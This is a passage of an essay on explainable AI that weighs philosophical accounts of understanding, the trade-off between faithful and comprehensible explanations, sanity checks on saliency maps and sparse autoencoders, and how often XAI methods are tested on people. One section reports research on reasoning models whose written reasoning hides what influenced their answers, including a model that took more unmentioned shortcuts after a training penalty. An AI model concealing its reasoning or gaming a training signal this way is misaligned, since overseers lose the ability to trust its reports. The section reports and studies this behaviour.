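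Páez also points out that people have different amounts of time. A parole officer may have a few minutes for each case. He found that no method in a large, then-recent survey of explanation methods came with a real experiment on how long people needed to understand the result.

Like Renftle and colleagues, he doubts that explanations reliably produce trust. Trusting a model means deciding to accept an output and act on it. Two doctors with the same explanation and accuracy figures may decide differently, because one has more to lose or dislikes risk more.

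The argument that XAI has no defined goal works only if understanding is the goal, which Krishnan would deny. This objection does not affect Páez's point about doctors and parole officers, because an explanation has to work with what its reader knows, whatever its purpose.

### Six abilities

Speith and colleagues turn what philosophers say about skill into something researchers can test. They collected accounts of understanding from philosophy, psychology, education and AI, found references to abilities in all of them, and sorted these abilities into six clusters.

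| Ability | What the person can do | Example from the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what a piece of information refers to | The manager reads "10" as April's rank |
| Assessing | Notice when an output or the system is inadequate | April judges whether her sex or race affected her rejection |
| Predicting | Anticipate roughly what the system will do | April judges whether she is likely to get an interview |
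| Intervening | Change something to reach a goal | April improves her next application; the developer changes how the model works |
| Explaining | Describe causes, or parts and how they interact | The manager tells April why she was rejected |
| Designing | Specify the parts and how they fit together to meet the requirements | The developer builds a system that is fair and accurate |

Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters in a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, though they say the order isn't strict. For example, a developer may be able to explain exactly how the model reached a ranking but not assess whether the ranking was sensible, because she knows nothing about the job.

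April needs more abilities than one might expect of a lay person. Speith and colleagues borrow the idea of informed self-advocacy from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argues that people need to be able to navigate systems of rules and hold decision-makers to account. To navigate the rules, April has to predict and, once the company has rejected her, intervene, for instance by gaining a skill and adding it to her application. To hold the company to account, she has to assess her rejection. If the criteria aren't self-explanatory, she also needs the manager to be able to explain them to her.

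The manager only needs to recognise a rank to follow the system's recommendations. That takes very little understanding, and a manager who answers for the decisions will need more. An outside auditor has to assess whether the system's rankings as a whole are fair and predict whether they will stay fair.

Most surprisingly, the developer may have built the hiring model and still lack the ability at the top of the pyramid. Speith and colleagues say that training a neural network doesn't count as designing it, because the developer can't specify how the finished system works. They read Rudin's call for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions as a demand that developers have this ability.

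Krishnan objects that abilities more plausibly result from interpretability than constitute it. Someone might understand a model perfectly but lack the words to explain it. Speith and colleagues more or less concede this, and say they are offering a useful way to specify understanding, not a definition. Conversely, people can seem to have an ability without understanding anything, by parroting an explanation or guessing well. Researchers can catch much of this by asking people to reword the explanation or predict a range of new cases. A philosopher with a stricter idea of understanding could still call such tests fallible, and Speith and colleagues accept that too.

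They also answer Krishnan's advice to pursue fairness or safety directly. They argue that many different goals depend on the same abilities, so researchers who know how to teach people to assess a model can use that knowledge for several goals. In a footnote, they admit that their position may be closer to Krishnan's than it appears. The two positions do look close, since on both views what April needs depends on what she is trying to do.

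*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl et al., 2023) distinguishes two types of understanding. Comprehension is knowing that something is the case, and enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something. Both can be shallow or deep. One of the paper's examples is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by repeating a verse and counting down. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the lines inside the loop repeat. With deep comprehension, she also notices that the program will print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness lets her make the song start at 77, and deep enabledness lets her rearrange the program to correct the grammar.

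Buschmeier and colleagues think the two types depend on each other, and that complex actions usually need some comprehension. A company could give April shallow enabledness by telling her to remove the gap by listing her freelance work. She could do this without comprehending anything about the model, but she wouldn't know what to do if the advice stopped working. They consider the differences between knowledge and understanding marginal, whereas de Regt treats understanding as a skill beyond knowledge. In practice this disagreement matters less than it sounds, because Buschmeier and colleagues count knowing how as knowledge.

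### From physicists to job applicants

De Regt and Dieks wrote about trained scientists and their theories, so anyone applying their criterion to a hiring system has to decide what takes the place of the theory. A short account of the neural network is a better candidate than the network itself. The only way to find out what follows from the network's weights is to run them, which is an exact calculation, so by their criterion the network is unintelligible to everyone. But if the developer knows that the model lowers the rank of anyone with a gap between jobs, and lowers it more for recent gaps, she can foresee without running a single application that people returning from parental leave will do badly.

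De Regt and colleagues describe a similar case in astrophysics. Researchers who simulate a star know the physics they put in, but the simulation may be so complicated that they can't see which assumptions produced which results. They understand the simulation once they can recognise its characteristic consequences. Some do this by picturing how the star evolves, and others prefer a mathematical derivation. The developer is in much the same position, because she has full access to something she made but needs skill to see what follows from it.

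April could use the short account of the model too, and might foresee the trouble with parental leave as quickly as the developer. So the criterion can apply to lay people. But most of de Regt's theory is about the standards of scientific communities, whose members have had similar training, so one can ask what makes a theory intelligible to physicists, for example. Rejected job applicants have no shared training, and what is obvious to one may baffle another. De Regt and colleagues compare nine disciplines, from mathematics to psychology, and leave room for other tests of intelligibility, but all nine are trained professions.

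De Jong and De Haro extend the theory beyond science. They define technological understanding as the ability to recognise how to achieve a practical aim by using an artefact, such as an MRI scanner. This definition could cover the hiring manager, who uses the ranking to find good employees and needs to know when it will help her do so. It fits April badly because the company uses the system on her for its own aims. De Jong and De Haro also develop their account in detail only for designers.

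On both Miller's and de Regt's accounts, a good explanation is good for somebody. Miller says that someone explains something to someone, and De Haro and de Regt similarly describe understanding as a relation between a theory, a phenomenon and a person. But de Regt's account doesn't require a second person. A physicist alone with a book on gases can meet his criterion by coming to see why heating raises the pressure.

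Because intelligibility also depends on skill, when a person can't follow an explanation, we can change the explanation or train the person. Universities mostly train the person, and a company can do the same with its developers, who may learn to read charts they couldn't read at first. Training fits the view of Biecek and Samek, who accept complex explanations if the developer can use them. But they can't judge such explanations by faithfulness alone, because a chart that no developer has the skill to read won't help anyone fix the model.

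Getting from de Regt's theory to the interaction view requires Páez's point that some people can't reasonably be expected to train. That point applies fully to April, who may deal with the system once in her life, but less to doctors, who can take a two-day course on reading a particular display without becoming computer scientists. Even for April, it shows only that the company should fit the explanation to what she knows, which a well-written letter might do. De Regt's theory can't settle whether she would understand more if she could ask questions, but experiments like the one by Mindlin and colleagues can.

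## Whether an explanation must be true to the model or clear to the person

A letter can fit what April knows and still be wrong about why the model rejected her. Such a letter is comprehensible but not faithful. XAI researchers want explanations to be both, but disagree about how much of one quality to give up for the other. Philosophers disagree about whether a partly false explanation can give someone understanding at all.

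### Right about ninety applicants, wrong about ten

Suppose the company replaces its ranking system with a model that invites an applicant only if her test score is at least 70 and she has no career gap. Of 100 applicants, 60 score at least 70, and ten of those, including April, have a gap. Someone then explains the model with a simpler rule, "invited if the score is at least 70".

| Applicants | Number | What the model does | What the explanation predicts |
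|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 70 or more, no gap | 50 | Invites | Invites |
| Score of 70 or more, gap | 10 | Rejects | Invites |
| Score below 70 | 40 | Rejects | Rejects |

The explanation matches the model on 90 of the 100 applicants, and on none of the ten with a high score and a gap.

The manager gets a rule she can remember, and it predicts most of the invitations. But the rule doesn't show her that the model rejects people with good scores because of a gap, so she has no reason to look at their applications again.

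April is told that people with her score get invited, which she knows is false in her case. The errors all concern people the model rejected, so the explanation is wrong for one in five of the people most likely to ask for it. The other forty get a true reason, but any of them who also have a gap won't learn that a better score wouldn't have been enough.

The developer will miss the gap penalty if she sees only the rule. The ten cases where the rule fails are more useful to her than the 90% figure, because she will probably notice what they have in common.

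April would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the model would have invited her if she had not had a gap. This is short and true, and it gives her something to object to. But it doesn't mention the test score, so the manager could not use it to predict other decisions. Someone with a score of 55 and a gap would need a different explanation, because both her score and her gap would have to change.

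Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss a way of writing the trade-off as a sum, which they take from Søgaard. The best explanation is the one that minimises a weighted total of its mismatch with the model and its own size. Counting size as the number of conditions, a version for the hiring example is

cost = *w* × (applicants it gets wrong) + (conditions it contains)

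The simple rule scores 10*w* + 1, and the full rule, with both conditions, scores 2, where lower is better. The full rule is therefore better whenever *w* is above 0.1, and the simple rule is better only if leaving out a condition matters more than avoiding ten wrong answers. The formula also leaves out who gets the wrong answers. Ten errors scattered at random would produce the same score as ten errors that all fall on people with career gaps.

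Schuster and Boge say the right level of detail depends on the context. Researchers debugging a model want a more faithful explanation, while a user deciding whether to trust a prediction would generally prefer a more abstract one that is easier to grasp. That is doubtful for the hiring manager. To decide whether to trust the model's rejection of April, she needs to know about the condition that the simple rule leaves out.

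### Rudin's objection

The full rule in this example is both perfectly faithful and easy to understand, so nobody has to choose. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants models to be like this whenever the stakes are high. She argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be equal to the model, and people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust it in any of them.

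This argument works against explanations meant to stand in for a whole model, like the simple rule above, but not against every post-hoc explanation. The counterfactual about April is completely true of the model, yet it couldn't replace the model.

Her second argument, which is harder to answer, is that an explanation can predict a model's outputs almost perfectly while relying on different features. Many models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, an explanation could predict the outputs fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", but it would misdescribe what the model computes. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. They fitted a simple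 model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would at least make readers less likely to mistake them for descriptions of how the model works.

Rudin also denies that people must usually give up accuracy to get a readable model. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more. She reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes.

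Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that developers should prefer readable models when they are equally accurate, but notes that many developers see a large advantage for neural networks in tasks such as translation and image recognition. Rudin's advice is easiest to follow in cases like the hiring model with two conditions. It is harder to follow for a system that reads the full text of résumés, where the company may have to decide whether an imperfect explanation is better than none.

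### Felicitous falsehoods

Philosophers have a similar dispute about science. They disagree over factivity, the requirement that whatever gives a person understanding must be true. The gas formula in the previous section shows why some reject this requirement. The formula is for molecules that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No real molecules are like that, yet students who learn the formula seem to understand gases better. Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and holds that science can't do without them. In her view, a model only has to be "true enough", meaning that it departs from the truth in ways that don't matter for the purpose at hand.

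Páez argues that explanations of opaque AI models can't be fully true. Traditionally, an explanation has to state the real causes or laws behind an event, and he thinks people can't know these for a deep neural network, even if they can inspect its training data and all its weights. He also argues that explanations don't need to be fully true, because what matters is whether the stakeholder understands. A subway map shows the wrong distances and tunnel positions, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way, but it must still show the right lines, stations and interchanges.

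The first step seems too strong. Anyone who can rerun the hiring model can establish that removing only the gap would have got April an invitation. Páez, who insists on distinguishing hypothetical statements from explanations, would call this a hypothetical statement. But once someone has established it, it is hard to see why it would be false to say that the model rejected her because of the gap.

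An example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard challenges the second step. A man believes that vandals burned down his house, but the cause was faulty wiring. He doesn't understand why his house burned down, however coherent his story is. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

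Both examples are convincing and compatible. Newton's errors make no noticeable difference to a bridge, while the man is wrong about what caused the fire. Some philosophers, whom Páez calls moderate factivists, make roughly this distinction and require only the central claims to be true. By that standard, if April accepts the simple rule, she is in the same position as the man whose house burned down, because the rule omits the gap that is the reason for her rejection.

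Páez wants a simplified model to be as faithful as possible, "absolutely transparent" about its limits, and comprehensible to its intended user. In the hiring example, the company could meet the second condition by adding "for applicants without a career gap" to the simple rule. This would make the rule entirely true, but also much more embarrassing for the company.

### Are explanations rationalisations?

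Fleisher defends methods like LIME, which use a simpler model to imitate the original. He sets out what he calls the rationalisation objection in its best form:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the original model.
2. It doesn't always give the same output as the original.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
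4. So XAI explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two premises, since people use LIME because it is simpler than the model. He rejects the third because it would rule out much of science. His most extreme case is a model of vampire bats, which share blood from their hunts with hungry companions. To explain how this sharing could evolve, biologists treat the bats as players in a repeated game in which those who share do better in the long run. The model assumes that the population is infinite and that bats reproduce asexually. Both are false, but they remove complications that would hide the pattern the biologists are looking for.

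He argues that the falsehoods in LIME have the same three benefits as those in scientific models. They simplify, and they flag what doesn't matter, for instance by greying out the parts of a photograph that had no important effect on the label. They also focus attention on one pattern among many, the effect of small changes to the input. A loan applicant may learn more from hearing that a slightly higher income would change the decision than from a complete account of the network.

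This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an explanation is worthless as soon as it departs from the model. But ignoring a factor helps only if the factor doesn't matter. The simple hiring rule also simplifies, but it is wrong because it sets the effect of the gap to zero. Fleisher recognizes that mistakes can make a model simpler too, and he treats the three benefits as evidence only if the explanation is otherwise well supported. He admits that many current explanations may not be, since LIME and SHAP, for example, can disagree about which features mattered most. He concludes that researchers have no reason in principle to give up on post-hoc explanation.

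Fleisher is also stricter about the reasons people are owed. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because of her low income, he says, her income needs to be what drove the decision. So even his defence of false explanations wouldn't justify the company sending April the simple rule.

### Sullivan's line between idealisation and deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks which falsehoods are acceptable. She compares the gas law with a 2021 Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. The gas law ignores interactions between molecules, which hardly affect the result at low pressure and high temperature. The falsehood in the Dutch model did affect the result. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers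 later removed the assumption.

The principle behind this comes from Michael Strevens, who holds that a good idealisation distorts only things that make no difference to what it explains. Sullivan turns it into rules that researchers could use to test an explanation, and the rules can be tried out on the hiring model:

- *Map* requires the explanation and the model to give the same output for every input. The simple rule fails, because it gives ten applicants the wrong result.
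- *Elimination* looks at one decision at a time. The researcher removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still decides the same way. If the model reads a blank entry as "no gap", the simple rule passes for ninety applicants and fails for April and the other nine.
- *Prob* requires another rule to hold with more than a chosen probability. Applied to map, the simple rule passes with a threshold of 0.85 and fails with one of 0.95.

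The elimination test detects Rudin's second problem, which the map test can fail to detect. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal history, but an explanation based on race happens to predict its every output. The explanation would pass the map test but fail the elimination test, because it treats age and criminal history as irrelevant even though removing them would change the model's decisions.

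Sullivan suggests that prob may suit debugging, while users may want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one. The point about users is right about April, but the point about debugging is less convincing, because the ten cases a probability threshold lets a developer ignore are the ones that would lead her to the fault.

She concludes that leading methods often fail. In one 2019 comparison, the best method matched the original model about 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important feature. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination itself, but Samek and others had already proposed what seems to be a similar test, which judges explanations by altering the input and measuring the effect.

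Counterfactuals can't be false about the model in the same way, because the method generates them by running it. Sullivan thinks they can still deceive if people use them for the wrong purpose. She separates understanding a decision from recourse, which means advice on how to get a better one. Such advice can only mention things a person can change. Suppose the original ranking system marked April down mostly for her gap, but the company told her only that a higher test score would have lifted her into the top five. That could be sound advice, but it would conceal the main reason for her rank. Sullivan would allow the company to say it, provided it made clear that it was recommending a change and not explaining why the model ranked her tenth.

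This is the most useful position in the debate because it replaces the question of whether explanations may be false with one that researchers can check case by case. But it works only if someone can run the checks. April can't, so she has to rely on the company to tell her what kind of statement it has given her.

### What perfect faithfulness would not provide

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that there is a limit to how much scientists can learn from a faithful explanation, although Rudin's objection might suggest that people understand more as an explanation gets closer to the model. Scientists often explain a model to learn about whatever it predicts, so they need the model to be reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and the explanation to be faithful to the model. Oh and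 Jin argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't show that the world works the way the model does.

Even if the hiring model predicts job performance very accurately and the company knows its full rule, the company can't conclude that career gaps make people worse at the job. Accuracy measures how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model, but neither shows how gaps and performance are connected. Managers at this company may give people with gaps less training, and if that is why they perform worse, the model would be just as accurate and the explanation just as faithful.

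Oh and Jin distinguish how-actually explanations, which identify what really produces a phenomenon, from how-possibly explanations, which offer a candidate worth investigating. A faithful account of a reliable model can support a how-possibly explanation, but it can't support a how-actually one on its own. Oh and Jin count having a how-possibly explanation as a form of objectual understanding, or grasping how the parts of a subject are related, because that can rest on probable connections without a full explanation. Even a candidate needs support from outside the model, such as existing theory or an experiment. A more detailed account of the network's circuits would not remove this need, since it would only describe the network better.

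This weakens the comparison between LIME and the gas law, though it doesn't affect April's question, which is about the model. A physicist uses the gas law to study gases, whereas someone who uses LIME is studying another model. Even if she comes to understand that model, she may not understand the world any better.

### Explanations that hardly depended on the model

Explanations of a model don't always depend on the model, although philosophers mostly assume that they do, at least in part. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found this by testing methods that produce saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's label. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. This destroys what the network has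 learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal.

The maps did change when they were made with GradCAM or with plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values along the way, stayed practically the same, as did those from guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. In a second test, the researchers trained a network to memorise training data with shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image, such as most of a handwritten digit.

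Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output. This helps explain why people had found them convincing, since a clear outline of a bird looks like a good reason to label a picture "bird". With another method, integrated gradients, the bird's outline remained visible even though randomising the network had scrambled which pixels counted for and against the label, a change that someone looking only at the picture could have missed.

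A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the results depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and a useless one may both outline it. The reply's experiments used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the right label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. This counters the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but it doesn't show that the method is faithful. The reply also notes that researchers generally don't know what the correct map would be.

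Researchers have since run similar checks on sparse autoencoders, the pattern-finding tools that Nanda's team used. A common way to score them is to have a language model describe each pattern, then test whether the description predicts where the pattern appears in a text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on normal language models and on copies with random weights, and in many settings the scores were similar. But the patterns from the random models tended to respond to one or a few words or word fragments, while those from the trained models became less tied to single words in the later layers. The descriptions of the random models' patterns may have been accurate even though those models contained little worth describing.

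Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder, then froze those parts or let them change only slightly during training. On one architecture, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The researchers also built artificial data with known patterns. In the more realistic version, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the patterns and the fourth recovered 43%.

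These checks can show that a method is bad but not that it is good. Schuster and Boge recommend using several methods and trusting what they agree on, but warn that all the methods may give the same wrong explanation. They therefore also require each method to give consistent results across similar cases before its agreement with the others counts.

### Text that reads well

Written explanations show most clearly how much an explanation's clarity can differ from its faithfulness to the model. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews. The interviewees mentioned cues such as whether the reviewer described a real experience and whether the emotion seemed plausible. The researchers then had a language model use these cues to write explanations of a fake-review detector's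 decisions. They showed 166 people these explanations alongside others that highlighted the words that had most influenced the detector. People preferred the written explanations on all six measures, including understandability and trust, and often described the highlighting as arbitrary.

That is good evidence that the written explanations were easier to understand, but no evidence that they were faithful to the model. People recognised the reasons because the researchers had collected them from people, and the detector may have relied on something else. Naveed and colleagues say that the highlighting is faithful but hard for users to understand, while the text makes sense to users but has an uncertain connection to the model. They propose testing explanations for both faithfulness and comprehensibility, and note that their own study measured only people's perceptions.

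Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, object to choosing explanations by how intuitive people find them. They distinguish a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, from an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. If researchers keep whichever methods produce the most appealing results, they will tend to get justifications. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that convincing but poorly chosen explanations can lead people to follow flawed outputs, and that overly complex ones can make people distrust good outputs. A company that responded to Freiesleben and König by sending April pages of accurate detail would run into the second problem.

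Language models that write out their reasoning before answering raise the same question, since the text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the test covers only one kind of influence. But its advantage is that the researchers knew what had changed the answer, as the developer does when she adds only a gap to an application.

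Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful to what the model does. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

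Reasoning that people can follow may not be the most useful kind for training a model either. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained language models on several kinds of reasoning text, including DeepSeek R1's original reasoning, summaries of it, and explanations written afterwards. Models trained on the original reasoning performed best, but the 100 people who rated the texts found it the hardest to interpret. A developer might therefore have good reason to train the hiring system on reasoning that April couldn't follow. The company would then have to write her a separate explanation, and someone would have to check it against what the model does.

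## Whether explanations must be tested on people

Researchers can show that April's explanation is true by checking it against the model, but to find out whether she understands it, they would have to test it on her or someone like her. Most XAI papers report no such test. Some researchers see this as a serious failing, while others, including Biecek and Samek, think many of these papers didn't need one.

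### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Some showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as a short list of rules, and then looked for the best model of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim divided the ways of evaluating an explanation into three levels.

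*Application-grounded evaluation* uses real people and real tasks. For example, some hiring managers might choose among actual applicants with the system's explanations and others without them, and the company would later compare how well their choices turned out. Doshi-Velez and Kim say researchers should also compare the system's explanations with ones written by people. A good result is strong evidence that the explanations help these managers, but such experiments are slow and expensive, and the result may not hold in other settings, such as a hospital.

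*Human-grounded evaluation* uses real people and simplified tasks. The participants can be lay people, who are easier to recruit and cheaper to pay. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (forward simulation), or say what would have to change to get a different output. Mindlin and colleagues used forward simulation when they asked people what an income model would predict. An experiment like this can show which explanations people understand best, for instance when they are short of time, but not whether a company using those explanations will hire better people.

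*Functionally-grounded evaluation* uses a formal measure instead of people. Two such measures are the simple hiring rule's 90% match with the model and the number of conditions in a rule. Researchers can compute these with little effort for thousands of explanations. But Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation is most appropriate once experiments on people have shown that the measure, or the type of model, is a good one. They also accept it when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

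### Do formal scores predict understanding?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness, a common formal measure, predicts how well people understand. They showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had labelled A or B, with highlighting meant to show which part of the graph had decided the label. The highlighting was entirely correct for one group and overlapped with the correct region by 85%, 70% or 55% for the other three. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the labels of 20 new graphs. The graphs were artificial so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

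People did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Improving a method's score from 55% to 70% may therefore not help the people who use its explanations. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Baer and colleagues also review two earlier studies, both with images, that found no clear link between formal scores and how people performed.

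The experiment used one kind of explanation and an artificial task, so its exact thresholds probably won't apply to hiring. Faithfulness still matters, because someone who predicts well from partly wrong highlighting has received false information about the model.

It also shows that tests on people have problems of their own. Some participants predicted the labels accurately but misidentified the pattern the AI had used. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so asking people whether they understand may be least reliable when an explanation is flawed.

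### How many papers include a test on people?

The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 XAI papers in Scopus, a research database. Of these, 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the XAI papers, reported a study with people. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or 40%.

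The figure is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and nobody looked for tests in the other 18,001 papers. The search also required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", and did not accept "study" as the second word. The abstract by Baer and colleagues mentions "a user study" with 200 participants but has none of the required phrases, so this search would have missed it.

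Other searches have found more user studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) examined 220 published by July 2022. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's team found.

The total of 18,254 is also a poor basis for a percentage, because it includes papers whose methods were not meant for lay readers. Suh and colleagues concede that people who use explanations to make scientific discoveries, or to study how a system works, may not need broad tests of whether humans can interpret them, but they believe papers for these users are a small minority. Their best reply to critics is that even if they had missed nine out of ten tests, the true share would be only 7%.

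They read 253 papers and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 109 had not tested their method on people, although their titles or abstracts used phrases like "human feedback" or "end-user evaluation". Some of these had only compared the method's output with labels people had supplied earlier.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) covers 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do, and they agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. Based on the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. In a smaller check of one computer vision conference and one language-processing conference, just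 under 20% claimed a user study. An earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh's team cites, also found about one in five.

| Count | Papers | How the researchers identified tests on people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a general database | Phrases in the title or abstract, then reading the matches | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | A language model's answers about each paper | 11% |
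| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Papers from a vision and a language conference | The same | 19–20% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | A review of how each paper evaluated its method | About 20% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. They say their criticism isn't aimed at research on model internals, but 19% of the papers in their sample were about mechanistic interpretability. If none of those papers included a user study, excluding them would raise the share with a user study from 11% to about 14%.

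Whichever count one uses, most XAI papers in these samples have no user study. Whether too few have one depends on what the papers claimed and for whom, but neither Suh's team nor Moshkovitz's sorted its papers by intended reader.

### What practitioners say

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. Participants could choose more than one answer to most questions.

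| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What were the explanations for? | Understanding patterns in data 58.8%; enhancing trust 58.8%; debugging and improving a model 52.9%; complying with regulations 8.8% |
| Who was the audience? | Machine-learning researchers and practitioners 61.8%; experts in other fields 50.0%; non-experts 29.4% |
| How did you check that they were correct? | Comparison with expert knowledge 44.1%; sanity checks 38.2%; a quantitative metric 35.3%; a user study 11.8% |

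The question was about correctness, and a user study is a poor way to find out whether an explanation matches a model, so the 11.8% is less alarming than it looks. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is also risky, as the example of the tumour scans with a hospital stamp showed. It is more worrying that 23.5% had not checked correctness at all, or had assumed it because the explanations fitted their expectations.

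Fifteen respondents (44.1%) said it was hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. The survey combined these two problems in one answer, so some of the 15 may themselves have struggled to understand the results. The same number did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Still, about three quarters of respondents said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. The sample is small and mostly academic, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who liked explanations may have been keener to take part.

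### Baselines and placebos

Pičulin and colleagues argue that XAI needs user studies because its ultimate purpose is to give society what it wants from AI, and formal measures alone can't show whether it does. But they also think the current state of user studies is holding the field back. They report that most of the studies they analysed lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. The studies also often used participants and settings unlike those in real use.

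Suh and colleagues saw similar problems in the 128 papers they examined. Thirteen didn't say how many people took part. Many recruited college students, even for tools intended for pilots or doctors. Some just asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative that contained grammatical errors.

A baseline is what researchers compare an explanation with. Suppose an experiment on the hiring system gives these invented results:

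| What the managers see | Good choices |
|---|---|
| Applications only | 60% |
| Applications and ranking | 72% |
| Applications, ranking and placebo explanation | 75% |
| Applications, ranking and real explanation | 75% |

If the researchers compared only the first and last rows, they might credit the explanation with a gain of 15 percentage points. The ranking accounts for 12 of these, and the placebo row shows that the other three don't depend on the explanation's content. Perhaps the managers look at an application for longer when there is more text beside it.

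A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but gives the reader no new information about how the model reached its output. An example is "April ranks tenth because nine applicants scored higher." The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people will accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested such explanations in a system that recommended healthy choices and found that they raised trust as much as real ones did.

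Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) complain that most user studies only survey people about a new explanation method and compare their answers with those of people who got no explanation. They expect almost any explanation to do better than none in such a survey. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, they asked 189 people to choose when fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money. During practice, one group got real explanations, another got placebo explanations and a third got none. All three groups then took a test without help.

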